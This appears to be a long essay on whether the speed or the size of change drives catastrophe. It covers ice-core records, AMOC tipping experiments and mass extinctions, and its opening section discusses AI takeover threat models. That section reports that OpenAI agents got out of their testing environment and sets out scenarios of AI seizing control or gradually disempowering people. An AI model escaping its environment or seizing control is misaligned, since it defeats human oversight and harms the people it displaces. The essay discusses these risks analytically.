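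But the simulated agents cannot talk or hack their way past an authorisation. OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environment in July 2026, so permissions may not stay fixed as intelligence grows. Luuk accepts that a superintelligence could exploit flaws in existing systems, and that the bottlenecks he describes are weaker in the digital world.

### Catastrophes that nobody notices

Some catastrophes may be more dangerous because they are slow. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence seizes control in a single overt event. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure infrastructure, mass surveillance and economic disruption build up, and each makes the others harder to remedy. Society becomes more fragile until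 a shock that it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. The collapse may be sudden, but most of the damage happens before it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline in human influence that requires neither a final shock nor an AI that plots against anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, each company or government has a reason to replace them, and those that refuse fall behind. People then lose the wages, votes and bargaining power they would need to reverse the process. Losses in one area also make resistance harder in others, for example when companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that suit them.

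A large loss can go unnoticed if it happens slowly. Suppose people react only when their influence over important decisions falls by more than 5 percent in a year. If it falls by 6 percent, they notice at once and stop the decline with 94 percent of their influence intact. If it falls by 2 percent a year, nobody reacts, and half of it is gone after about 34 years. Slowing the decline from 6 to 2 percent a year would therefore lead to a much larger loss. An alarm set at 10 percent below the original level would go off in both cases, in the second year of the fast decline and the sixth year of the slow one. The possibility of gradual loss is thus a reason to measure influence against a fixed starting point.

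People seem to forget what used to be normal. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than two billion Twitter posts. Americans posted less about unusual temperatures once they had experienced them for a few years, and their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the previous two to eight years. The unusual temperatures still put them in a worse mood, so they had not become comfortable with the change.

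This example is evidence for the mechanism, but not for the forecast that AI will gradually take away people's influence. It also leaves out the advantages of slow change, which gives unions, courts and voters longer to organise. Slowness makes the loss harder to notice, but the harm depends on how much influence people lose. If they ended up with none, the outcome would be just as bad if the loss had taken only five years.

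### A level is dangerous only relative to protection

Those who stress speed reply that the safety of a given level depends on the protection in place when it is reached. A wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C is deadly outdoors but survivable in an air-conditioned room, and a city with an extra century to prepare can build sea walls. No comparable protection exists for the Greenland ice sheet.

Suppose the most capable AI that society can handle is at level 10 today, and that this safe level rises by 1 a year. AI at level 20 is then disastrous if it arrives in five years but safe if it arrives in ten. But if the safe level can never rise past 15, AI at level 20 is disastrous whenever it arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis covers only AI built with something like present techniques and understanding, so they do not quite claim that such a ceiling exists. They think understanding is improving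 far too slowly, and want an international halt rather than a slowdown. Part of their disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how much time is needed, and whether a year or two would make any difference.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a former colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares makes the missing premise explicit. One version of the argument for doom holds that superintelligence would be fatal in a world like today's, and that it will arrive in such a world. The second step fails if weaker AI transforms the world first. The former colleague doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares mean to rely on that step, but Clara Collier, who reviewed their book, thinks they need something close to it. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she writes that their scenario makes sense only if the first AI to match human abilities is radically different from its predecessors. Lawfare also lists what happens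 before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open.

In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulation by other AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. They find that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do today, and that both consider extinction unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

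Slowing some stretches of progress may matter more than slowing others. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill favours slowing the intelligence explosion but leans towards thinking that faster progress before it would be mildly good. He argues that if the explosion began sooner, a shortage of computing power would constrain it more and make it last longer.

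Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, hopes to keep raising the level at which a misaligned AI could endanger the world. Aligned AI systems would help people monitor and defend against misaligned ones, which would have to stay below that level. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

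## Abrupt climate shifts as fast causes or fast responses

Greenland's climate shifted suddenly more than twenty times during the last ice age, so the argument over speed and size can draw on past events as well as models. These shifts are the usual examples of abrupt climate change, but they support the argument from speed only if their causes were also fast.

### What the ice records

Each year's snow on the Greenland ice sheet becomes a thin layer of ice. Dust and dissolved salts vary with the seasons, so researchers can count the layers back for about 60,000 years. They estimate past temperatures mainly from oxygen, because snow that forms in colder air contains less of the heavy isotope oxygen-18. Oxygen-18 levels also depend on where the moisture came from and when in the year the snow fell, so researchers check the estimates against nitrogen isotopes in trapped air bubbles. When the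 surface warms suddenly, the older snow below stays cold for a while, and the heavier nitrogen isotope drifts down towards the cold. The amount of extra heavy nitrogen in the bubbles indicates how much the surface warmed.

Scientists call the sudden warmings Dansgaard–Oeschger events, after the ice-core researchers Willi Dansgaard and Hans Oeschger. About 25 occurred between roughly 115,000 and 11,700 years ago. In each, Greenland warmed by about 5 to 16 °C, usually within decades. It then cooled gradually for centuries or millennia before falling sharply back to glacial temperatures. The time between the start of one event and the next ranged from little more than a thousand years to many thousands.

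The standard layer count could be wrong by about 100 years at 11,700 years ago and by about 2,600 years at 60,000 years ago. The duration of a single warming is more certain than its date, because measuring it requires counting only a few dozen layers.

The Younger Dryas was a return to near-glacial cold from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, after the ice age had begun to end. It finished with Greenland warming by about 10 °C, give or take 4 °C. Jørgen Peder Steffensen and colleagues reported in 2008 that during this warming and the one before the Younger Dryas, the source of Greenland's snowfall shifted within one to three years, while the air temperature took about 50 years to change.

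Antarctica tended to warm slowly while Greenland was cold and to cool slowly while Greenland was warm. One would expect this pattern if the Atlantic overturning circulation sometimes carried much less heat north. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the geochemist Wallace Broecker with pioneering the idea that disturbances to this circulation could rapidly reorganise the climate.

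### Four candidate causes

A slow forcing may have caused the abrupt shifts by crossing a critical level. *Abrupt glacial climate shifts controlled by ice sheet changes* (Zhang et al., 2014) found that gradual changes in the height of the northern ice sheets could produce rapid shifts in a climate model, because taller ice redirects the winds. If the real shifts happened this way, slower ice growth would have delayed them but not prevented them.

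The climate may also have oscillated by itself. In *Atmospheric CO2 control of spontaneous millennial-scale ice age climate oscillations*, Guido Vettoretti and colleagues (2022) ran a climate model that swung between cold and warm states under constant forcing, provided carbon dioxide was within a certain range. The speed of a forcing can't explain shifts that happen when the forcing doesn't change.

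Random fluctuations, or noise, are a third possibility. In *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010), Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen looked for two warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation, before Dansgaard–Oeschger events. They found neither and concluded that noise had probably caused the events. Niklas Boers (2018) later found warning signs in the faster fluctuations of a more detailed record. Even if the signs were absent, that would only count against a slow approach to a critical level. It would not distinguish noise from rate-induced tipping, since neither has to produce them.

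Only the fourth candidate, a sudden release of freshwater, is itself a fast forcing. Many researchers attribute the Younger Dryas to meltwater from the North American ice sheet that changed course and reached the ocean through the St Lawrence or, on more recent evidence, the Arctic. But a large enough flow of freshwater could stop the circulation even if it built up slowly. Freshwater also explains coolings better than warmings, and it sometimes arrived too late to have started the cooling. Stephen Barker and colleagues (2015), in *Icebergs not the trigger for North Atlantic cold events*, found that icebergs typically reached their site south of Iceland after the sea there had begun to cool.

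These causes could have worked together. If slow changes made the sea ice retreat suddenly, that retreat would have been a fast forcing on the ocean beneath it. Rate-induced tipping of the ocean is then possible, since it occurs in Henry Stommel's classic model of the overturning circulation (Lohmann 2026, *Predicting tipping points*). But slowing the original forcing might not have slowed the sea ice's retreat.

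The Greenland record is therefore strong evidence that the climate can change within decades, but weak evidence that a slower forcing would have prevented any of these changes.

### Experiments that vary only the speed

Researchers can run the same forcing at several speeds in a model. Most such experiments concern the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. If extra freshwater dilutes the surface, less water sinks, so the current weakens and brings less salt, which makes the surface even fresher. According to *Meltwater from West Antarctic ice sheet tipping affects AMOC resilience*, scientists mainly understand a collapse of the circulation in terms of this feedback.

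Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner (1997) were among the first to show, in *Influence of CO2 emission rates on the stability of the thermohaline circulation*, that the speed of a rise in carbon dioxide could affect whether the circulation survives. In their simplified climate model, which averages each ocean from east to west, the circulation shut down permanently when carbon dioxide rose to 750 parts per million within 100 years, or by about 1 percent a year. It only weakened when carbon dioxide reached the same level more slowly. They attributed the difference to how quickly heat and freshwater can pass from the surface into the deep ocean. Slow warming gives the deep water time to become lighter too, so surface water can still sink.

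Meltwater can have the same effect in a more detailed ocean model. In *Risk of tipping the overturning circulation due to increasing rates*, Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021) used Veros, a global ocean model. They first raised the freshwater input to the North Atlantic very slowly to find the threshold at which the circulation collapsed. They then raised the input to levels below that threshold over 10 to 150 years, imitating accelerating melt from Greenland, according to *Unfortunate timing and rate of change may be enough to tip* (2021), a University of Copenhagen announcement. The circulation often collapsed anyway, but it kept going when they raised the input to the same level more slowly.

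The rate of increase still mattered when the endpoint was held fixed, but there was no single critical rate. Tiny differences in the ocean's starting state or in the rate of increase could determine whether the circulation collapsed. Ritchie and colleagues describe the boundary between the two outcomes as apparently fractal-like.

Comparing one run at each speed can therefore mislead. Nathaniel and colleagues examined ten runs of a NASA climate model with identical forcing from a single emissions scenario. The circulation stayed fairly strong in eight runs and became much weaker in two. A fair comparison of two speeds needs many runs at each, to see how often the circulation collapses.

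The Atlantic Ocean circulation may also collapse in stages. Lohmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2024), in *Multistability and intermediate tipping of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, found up to nine stable states under the same forcing. The states the circulation passed through on the way to collapse depended on how fast the meltwater increased.

### Whether more complex models agree

*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. The study raised carbon dioxide from 285 to about 1,160 parts per million at three speeds in the Community Earth System Model, which simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together. In the real atmosphere, carbon dioxide has recently risen by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

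| Rise in carbon dioxide (parts per million a year) | Years to reach the final level | Atlantic overturning circulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,750 | still strong at 5.5 °C of warming |
| 2.5 | 350 | collapse begins at 2.02 °C |
| 5 | 175 | collapse begins at 1.99 °C |

The slow run passed about 2 °C and continued for more than another 3 °C, although someone who saw only the two faster runs would have concluded that the circulation has a critical level at about that temperature.

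Under slow warming, more water evaporates from the Atlantic and less sea ice melts into it, so the ocean becomes saltier and its circulation more stable. This takes centuries because the saltier water has to spread through the deep Atlantic. Fast warming can weaken the circulation within decades because it makes the surface water lighter much faster than the water below, so the surface water stops sinking before the stabilising changes occur.

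The first draft compared the slow run with standard emissions scenarios, which differ from it in final warming and in their mix of gases and aerosols as well as in speed, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of speed. One reviewer objected to this in the *Peer Review File* (2026) and recommended a fast run that ends at the same carbon dioxide level. The published paper has two such runs.

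Van Westen and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a much simpler model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes. In this model, the circulation has no strong state if the freshwater input exceeds a critical amount. That amount falls from 0.486 to 0.342 million cubic metres a second as the air over the far North Atlantic warms by 5 °C. If the input stays at 0.40, that much warming causes a collapse at any speed. But suppose the input falls as the ocean warms, so that

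freshwater input = 0.40 − 0.0325 × (ocean warming in °C).

The ocean must then warm by about 1.8 °C to bring the input below the final critical amount. If the air warms over 500 years, the ocean eventually warms by about 3 °C, the input falls to 0.30, and the circulation survives. If the air warms over 100 years, the ocean lags, the input stays above the critical amount for too long, and the circulation collapses.

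The fast path crosses a critical level here, which is unusual for rate-induced tipping. It crosses only because the ocean has not yet adjusted to the air temperature. A strong circulation remains possible at the final air temperature, so the tipping is still attributable to the rate of change.

The main result calls for caution, partly because van Westen and colleagues ran each speed only once. They also started with 0.45 million cubic metres a second of added freshwater, close to their model's critical level of about 0.5, which is roughly 65 times Greenland's present melt rate. They defend this as a correction for known errors that make the model's circulation too stable. But the starting state matters a great deal, since with less added freshwater the circulation recovered under a moderate emissions scenario that otherwise caused a collapse. The collapsed circulation might also eventually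 recover at the higher temperature, in which case speed would have caused a disruption lasting centuries instead of a permanent change.

Their estimate of a critical rate for the real world is much weaker than the experiment. They expect a collapse to begin at about 2.5 °C of warming, perhaps around 2060. Reaching that from today's roughly 1.5 °C means warming by 0.29 °C per decade, which they call the implied critical rate. But this is only the speed of one path on which they expect a collapse. The circulation might also collapse on a slower path, so the true critical rate could be well below 0.29 °C per decade. In their own experiment, the critical rate could lie anywhere between the speeds of the slow run and the first fast run, which differ by a factor of five.

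The mechanism also appears in other models, but its importance varies. Hankel (2024), in *The effect of CO2 ramping rate on the transient weakening*, found that a faster rise to the same level of carbon dioxide weakened the circulation more, though weakening is not the same as collapse. Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-dependent Tipping of the AMOC under CO2 increase*, used a simpler climate model in which the circulation eventually strengthens with warming, at carbon dioxide levels up to at least 16 times pre-industrial. It could still collapse, but only when carbon dioxide rose by about 2 percent a year to at least seven times the pre-industrial level. A sevenfold rise at that rate takes about a century. Terpstra and colleagues suggest that added freshwater might make the rate matter at lower carbon dioxide levels.

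*Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* found no collapse of this kind in another state-of-the-art model. The circulation weakened under strong warming, and more so with a high but plausible amount of Greenland melt, but the changes up to 2300 were neither abrupt nor irreversible over centuries. The experiment did not test different speeds, but it suggests that fast warming doesn't tip the circulation in every advanced model.

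In more complex models too, the speed of change can determine whether the circulation collapses. Lohmann considers it an open question how common this is in the most advanced models. These take so much computing time that researchers can rarely run them until they settle, which makes it hard to tell whether a stable state survived. Modellers also usually start from a steady ocean, whereas the real ocean already lags behind a changing climate, so their models may give the wrong critical rate.

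### What the fast shifts did to animals and people

A Dansgaard–Oeschger event was a fast forcing for ice-age animals and plants, whatever caused it. Many large mammals, including mammoths, woolly rhinoceroses and giant ground sloths, disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and researchers still dispute why.

In *Abrupt warming events drove Late Pleistocene Holarctic megafaunal turnover*, Alan Cooper and colleagues (2015) compared the climate record with 31 series of ancient DNA and radiocarbon dates covering 56,000 years. Regional populations tended to die out, or be replaced by others, around the time of abrupt warmings. The ancient DNA revealed replacements within a species that bones alone would not show.

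Abrupt warmings were frequent and extinction dates are imprecise, so the two can match by chance. About 18 warmings occurred between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago. If an extinction date could be wrong by 500 years either way, more than a third of dates chosen at random would match one. A match for one population is therefore weak evidence of a link, though a pattern across 31 series is harder to attribute to chance.

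Those who blame hunters point out that most of these species had already survived many abrupt warmings, as well as a warm period about 125,000 years ago. The final warming was therefore not new to them in speed or size, but humans were new to them in much of the world. Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, found that extinctions were most severe where humans were newcomers, and that the link between extinctions and climate was weak at most. However, they measured climate change as the difference between glacial and interglacial conditions, which tested the effect of its size better than the effect of its speed.

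Australia is a better test of whether the speed of climate change mattered. It lost most of its largest animals around 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, although the abrupt warmings were centred on the North Atlantic and had much weaker effects there. In North America, however, Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that declines in large animals tracked falling temperatures, with no consistent link to human numbers. That would suggest that the cold of the Younger Dryas mattered more than sudden warmth.

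Cooper and colleagues proposed that climate and people acted together. Abrupt climate shifts had always wiped out local populations, but survivors from elsewhere could recolonise the empty land. Hunting and human settlement may have blocked their movement. This is plausible, and it would mean that the fastest climate change an animal population could survive was slower after people arrived. Few plants seem to have gone extinct, and the best-known exception is a North American spruce.

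The effects on people are also unclear. Archaeologists have long suggested that the Younger Dryas pushed foragers in the Levant into farming by making wild food scarcer. But most of the firm evidence for cultivation dates from after the cold ended, so the warmer, steadier climate that followed may have mattered more.

### Evidence that a past shift was rate-induced

To show that the speed of a forcing caused a past shift, researchers would need a record of the forcing separate from that of the response. For the Younger Dryas, that means dating the meltwater and measuring its flow closely enough to tell whether it rose over ten years or a thousand. Researchers can date the response to within a few years from layers in Greenland's ice, but dates for floods in Canada are often uncertain by centuries. They would also have to compare speeds over similar lengths of time, since an average over a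 longer interval can hide a short burst.

They would then need a slower case for comparison, in which the same forcing reached at least the same level from a similar starting state without a shift following. The ice age is more promising than most of history because it contains so many events. If the circulation had repeatedly survived a certain flow of meltwater when the flow built up slowly, and usually collapsed when it built up fast, that would be strong evidence that the rate mattered. A single pair of episodes would not be enough, because the outcome can depend heavily on the ocean's starting state.

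A model could fill some of the gaps if it reproduced both the shifts and the quiet periods without separate adjustments for each. Researchers could then slow the forcing in the model and see whether the shift disappeared. Lohmann warns that geological records are uncertain and would rather look for smaller, more recent transitions, such as changes in how deeply surface water sinks in the Greenland Sea. Instruments there can measure the forcing and the response at the same time.

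## Whether mass extinctions track the speed or the size of climate change

People may have caused many of the ice-age extinctions, but they had no part in the far larger ones earlier. Palaeontologists recognise five mass extinctions as the Big Five. They occurred at the end of the Ordovician (about 443 million years ago), late in the Devonian (372), and at the ends of the Permian (252), Triassic (201) and Cretaceous (66). By the traditional estimates, each killed at least three-quarters of marine species. All five coincided with large changes in climate, so comparing them might show whether fast change kills more species than slow change of the same size.

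### Forty-five warmings and coolings

In 2021, Haijun Song and colleagues compared extinctions with the size and speed of temperature changes in 45 intervals of roughly 10 million years each, between about 450 and 15 million years ago. For each interval, they found the largest warming or cooling of surface seawater, mostly in the tropics and subtropics, and divided its size by its duration to get its speed. They estimated temperatures mainly from oxygen isotopes in fossils and from fatty molecules left by ancient microbes. They measured extinction using a database of about 850,000 fossil finds from 37,000 genera (groups of closely related species).

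They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measurements put the intervals in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Temperature changes compared | Number | Correlation of extinction with size | Correlation of extinction with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Warmings | 20 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Coolings | 25 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| All except the Big Five | 40 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

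Larger and faster temperature changes were both associated with more extinction, although the result for the speed of cooling could easily be due to chance. Overall, extinction correlated slightly more strongly with the size of the change than with its speed, while for warming the reverse was true. These differences are too small to mean much, because with 45 intervals, a measured correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

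Song and colleagues also proposed thresholds based on the Big Five, all of which involved a temperature change of at least about 5.2 °C and a speed of more than 10 °C per million years. They concluded that warming of 5.2 °C above pre-industrial levels at present speeds would probably cause a comparable mass extinction, and that heavy use of fossil fuels could bring that much warming by about 2100.

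In the paper's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer noted that the temperatures for most intervals in the draft came from one or two publications and a single region, so a regional change could be mistaken for a global one. Another, the palaeobiologist Carl Reddin, pointed out that researchers originally singled out the Big Five because their extinction rates were statistical outliers. A threshold based on them need not mark a point at which ecosystems start to behave differently, and a smaller extinction could still be disastrous for people.

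### Why size and speed are hard to separate

Speed in this study is size divided by duration, so it depends partly on size. If every change had taken the same amount of time, the changes would rank in the same order by speed as by size, and the two correlations with extinction would be identical.

The durations actually ranged from 50,000 to 6.5 million years, which reduces but does not remove the overlap between size and speed. If sizes varied by a factor of 10 and durations by a factor of 100, both evenly on a logarithmic scale and independently of each other, size and speed would have a correlation of about 0.45. In that case, even if extinction depended only on size, with a correlation of 0.63, it would still have a correlation of about 0.28 with speed.

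The measured correlation with speed was 0.57, which suggests that duration mattered too. But uneven dating could produce the same result. Reddin suggested that geologists may have studied mass extinctions in finer detail than other periods. Finer dating reveals shorter and faster changes, so mass extinctions could look unusually fast even if they were not.

The proposed thresholds cannot separate size from speed either, because the Big Five exceeded both and almost every other event exceeded neither. A 5.2 °C change stays below the speed threshold only if it takes more than 520,000 years, and none of the 45 changes was both that large and that slow. Without such a case, nobody can tell whether the largest changes killed so many species because they were large or because they were also fast.

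### Measured speed falls over longer intervals

The measured speed of a past climate change depends partly on the interval over which geologists measure it. Suppose the sea warms by 5 °C in 1,000 years, cools by 2 °C over the next 9,000 years, and then stays at that temperature for another 90,000 years. The average speed of warming would be 5,000 °C per million years over the first 1,000 years, 300 °C per million years over the first 10,000, and 30 °C per million years over the full 100,000.

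In 2015, David Kemp and his colleagues showed that temperature changes throughout the geological record appear slower when measured over longer intervals. They compared the speeds of 194 published temperature changes with the intervals over which researchers had measured them. Each tenfold increase in the interval reduced the measured speed by a factor of about eight. Temperature trends pause and reverse, so a longer interval includes more time when the temperature was not moving towards its final value.

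By this rule, a typical change measured over 50,000 years, the shortest duration in Song and colleagues' data, would look about 80 times as fast as one measured over 6.5 million years, the longest. They left out intervals with few temperature measurements, which helps, but differences in duration this large could still account for much of the apparent variation in speed.

Comparisons with the present are even less reliable. Current warming of 0.27 °C per decade equals 27,000 °C per million years, or 2,700 times the proposed threshold of 10 °C per million years. But if the 1.4 °C of warming so far lasted for 100,000 years, a future geologist comparing a sample from before the warming with one from the end of that period would measure only 14 °C per million years. The review *Marine biological responses to abrupt climate change in deep time* (Kiessling, Reddin and colleagues, 2024) concludes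 that the threshold has no relevance for current rates.

This problem can make ancient changes look safer or slower than they were. At the end of the Permian, surface seawater warmed by about 10 °C in roughly 60,000 years. The surface ocean warmed about 42 times faster over the half-century before Kemp's study. But the Permian interval is 1,200 times as long, and on Kemp's rule the longer interval alone would reduce the measured speed by a factor of almost 600. Kemp and colleagues therefore think that the end-Permian warming probably exceeded modern speeds at times. They infer this from a general pattern, since no rock that old records individual decades.

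### The evidence for size

Kaiho (2022), in *Relationship between extinction magnitude and climate change*, found a much closer link between extinction and the size of climate change than Song and colleagues did. He used only crises in which the same rocks recorded both the extinction and the temperature change. Across six ancient crises and the present one, the size of the change in sea temperature correlated at 0.92 to 0.95 with the share of marine genera lost, depending on how he counted extinctions.

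| Crisis | Change in sea surface temperature | Approximate duration (years) | Marine genera lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | +7 °C | 100,000 | 40–52% |
| Late Devonian | −5 °C | 10,000 | 18–41% |
| Late Guadalupian (before the end of the Permian) | +4 °C | 100,000 | 5% |
| End-Permian | +10 °C | 20,000 | 56–66% |
| End-Triassic | −6 °C | 1,000 | 43–46% |
| End-Cretaceous | −7 °C | 10 | 39–45% |

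These figures seem to count against the argument from speed. The changes at the end of the Ordovician and the end of the Cretaceous were the same size, and similar shares of marine genera died out, although one change took about 10,000 times as long as the other. Across the six crises, using the midpoint of each range of losses, losses have a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the size of the change and only about 0.2 with its speed.

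Six cases are too few to settle the matter, and their durations are rough estimates. The end-Cretaceous cooling followed an asteroid impact that also darkened the sky, so temperature was not the only cause of death. All the large changes may also have been too fast for most animals to keep up with. If so, differences in speed among them would not have mattered, even if a much slower change would have been harmless.

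Kaiho himself thinks speed is essential. He argues that animals can migrate and survive when temperatures change over more than a thousand years. Several changes in his table took much longer, but he suggests that volcanic eruptions may also have caused brief coolings that left no trace in the rocks. If so, the table gives the wrong speeds for those crises, and possibly the wrong sizes.

Researchers also disagree about whether some extinctions are linked to warming or cooling. Kaiho links the end-Ordovician extinction to warming and the end-Triassic extinction to cooling, while Song and colleagues link the first to cooling and the second to warming. Kaiho also thinks their 5.2 °C threshold is too low for warming. He calculates that 5.2 °C at the sea surface corresponds to about 7 °C globally, and that a major marine extinction would take about 9 °C of global warming, which he does not expect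 before 2500 even in the worst scenario.

Coral reefs provide some separate evidence that the size of climate change matters more than its speed. Kiessling and colleagues report that reefs did as badly during long, gradual warming as during geologically rapid warming. This suggests that corals have limited ability to adapt to heat, even with a lot of time.

### A fast warming without a mass extinction

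The Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, is a useful test because it was fast but did not cause a mass extinction. A large release of carbon warmed the surface ocean by about 6 °C, within 5,000 to 20,000 years according to estimates that Kemp and colleagues cite. That is 300 to 1,200 °C per million years, whereas their figures give about 170 for the end-Permian warming. Song and colleagues found no other warming outside the Big Five mass extinctions that exceeded 10 °C per million years.

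Many species of benthic foraminifera, single-celled organisms that live on the seabed, died out. But *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (Rothman, 2017) notes that there is no evidence of other major extinctions. Exceeding the proposed speed threshold is therefore not enough to cause a mass extinction.

Those who stress size would naturally say that the warming was too small. The end-Permian warming was considerably larger, and even in the simple lag model a small enough change is harmless at any speed. The example therefore does not show that speed is unimportant for larger changes.

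The two events differed in other ways that could explain the outcome. Kiessling and colleagues point out that the later warming lasted only about 170,000 years, while the earlier one lasted millions. The continents were arranged differently, and the later ocean may have been better able to neutralise acid. Oxygen-poor water seems to have been less widespread in the later event, which matters because animals in warmer water need more oxygen but get less. Warming also tends to do more harm after a long warming trend than after a cooling trend. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* likewise suggests that biological crises may depend on how the climate and carbon cycle are organised as well as on the size of the disturbance.

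### Two phases of extinction in the Ordovician

The end-Ordovician extinction allows a comparison within a single crisis because it had two phases, one coinciding with the onset of an ice age and the other with the rapid warming that ended it. *Tempo of the Late Ordovician mass extinction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) dated the phases using 72 zircon crystals from ten beds of volcanic ash in South China. Uranium in zircon decays into lead at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives a crystal's age.

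| | Cooling phase | Warming phase |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature change | −9 °C | +7.3 °C |
| Duration | 340,000 years | 60,000 years |
| Temperature change per 100,000 years | 2.6 °C | 12.2 °C |
| Species lost per 100,000 years | 8.4% | 71.6% |
| Total species lost | about 29% | about 43% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the extinction rates. Temperature changed almost five times as fast in the warming phase, and species disappeared more than eight times as fast. They infer that the speed of climate change was a primary control on how fast species went extinct.

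The difference in total losses is much smaller. Multiplying each extinction rate by its duration gives losses of about 29 percent for the cooling phase and 43 percent for the warming phase, or about one and a half times as many species. These losses add up to roughly the total that Zhang and colleagues cite for the whole extinction, which suggests that both are percentages of the original number of species. In that case, the warming killed about 60 percent of the species that had survived the cooling, about twice the proportion that the cooling had killed.

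Comparing the extinction rate with the rate of temperature change exaggerates the link with speed because both are divided by the same duration. If exactly 36 percent of species had died out in each phase, the extinction rate would still have been almost six times as high in the shorter phase. The temperature would also have changed faster in that phase, so the two rates would have risen together even if speed had no effect on how many species died out.

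The evidence still gives the argument from speed some support. The warming was smaller than the cooling but killed more species, so the size of the temperature change alone can't explain the difference. However, the cooling had already damaged ecosystems when the warming began, and many of the species the warming killed had adapted to cold water. Either fact could explain the higher losses.

The dates are also too uncertain to establish which change was faster. The warming phase could have lasted anywhere from almost no time to about 370,000 years. At the upper end, the temperature would have risen by only 2 °C per 100,000 years, slower than the best estimate for the cooling. Two phases with such uncertain durations cannot support the Chinese Academy of Sciences' claim, in its press release *Tempo of Late Ordovician Mass Extinction Controlled by Rate of Climate Change* (2025), that the study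 demonstrates the dominant role of speed.

Earlier coolings in the Ordovician might serve as slower cases for comparison. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen isotope-based evidence for stepwise climate cooling*, report that biodiversity grew during earlier cooling but suffered when the climate cooled more rapidly. But the rapid cooling also took the climate from temperate to cold, so it differed in endpoint as well as speed.

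### When a critical rate becomes a critical amount

Daniel Rothman, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that both speed and size matter, but over different lengths of time. His theory concerns carbon rather than temperature. When carbon enters the ocean slowly, chemical processes have time to remove or neutralise it, so the danger depends on how fast it arrives. If it enters much faster than the ocean can respond, little of it is neutralised, and the danger depends on the total amount.

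Let M be the added carbon as a fraction of the inorganic carbon already in the ocean, t the time over which it arrives and τ the ocean's response time. Rothman's hypothesis is that catastrophe follows when

M > rt, if t is much longer than τ,

M > rτ, if t is much shorter than τ,

where r is the critical rate. The second limit doesn't contain t, so making a short release even shorter does not make it more dangerous.

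To estimate r, Rothman considered the carbon that leaves the ocean when dead organisms become buried in sediment. This removes about 23 percent as much carbon as normally enters the ocean. If burial stopped completely, the extra carbon left in circulation would equal 23 percent of the normal input, and any larger disturbance would need an unusual source. He assumed that the extra input grows steadily from zero to this maximum, so its average is half the maximum. The normal input would take 140,000 years to replace all the inorganic carbon in the ocean, which gives

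r = 0.23/(2 × 140,000 years).

Today's ocean takes about 10,000 years to respond to a change in acidity, mainly by dissolving carbonate sediments on the seabed. The critical amount is therefore about 0.82 percent of the ocean's 38,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or 310 billion tonnes. Rothman puts the uncertainty at 50 percent either way.

In Rothman's theory, the ocean could safely absorb about 3,100 billion tonnes of carbon over 100,000 years, but only about 310 billion over 1,000 years or 100. By the time of his paper, human activity had added about 155 billion tonnes since 1850. The carbon was entering the ocean about 30 times faster than the critical rate, but the total was only half the critical amount. In the projections he used, the total by 2100 ranges from just below the critical amount to 74 percent above it. Spreading the same addition over a few more centuries would make almost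 no difference, although it would give people more time to reduce the total. Even if the ocean crossed the threshold this century, Rothman would expect the consequences to unfold over roughly 10,000 years.

He tested the idea on 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle in the past 542 million years. Organic matter contains relatively little of the heavier isotope carbon-13, so a fall in carbon-13 in marine limestone suggests that carbon from organic matter has entered the ocean. Eight disturbances clearly exceeded the critical rate, and four of them coincided with mass extinctions. Of the other 23, only the Late Devonian disturbance coincided with one.

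Speed separated mass extinctions from other disturbances better than size did. Six disturbances without a mass extinction involved more carbon than any of the Big Five, but each took at least 500,000 years. The table compares some of the 31 disturbances. A peak extra input of 1 means the normal input doubled. The critical value is 0.23 ± 0.07.

| Disturbance | Added carbon as a share of the ocean's stock | Duration (years) | Peak extra input | Mass extinction |
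|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaisian (352 million years ago) | 73% | 1,510,000 | 0.13 | no |
| End-Permian | 24% | 60,000 | 1.13 | yes |
| Early Triassic | 23% | 250,000 | 0.26 | no |
| Palaeocene–Eocene | 12% | 83,000 | 0.41 | no |
| End-Triassic | 9% | 50,000 | 0.49 | yes |

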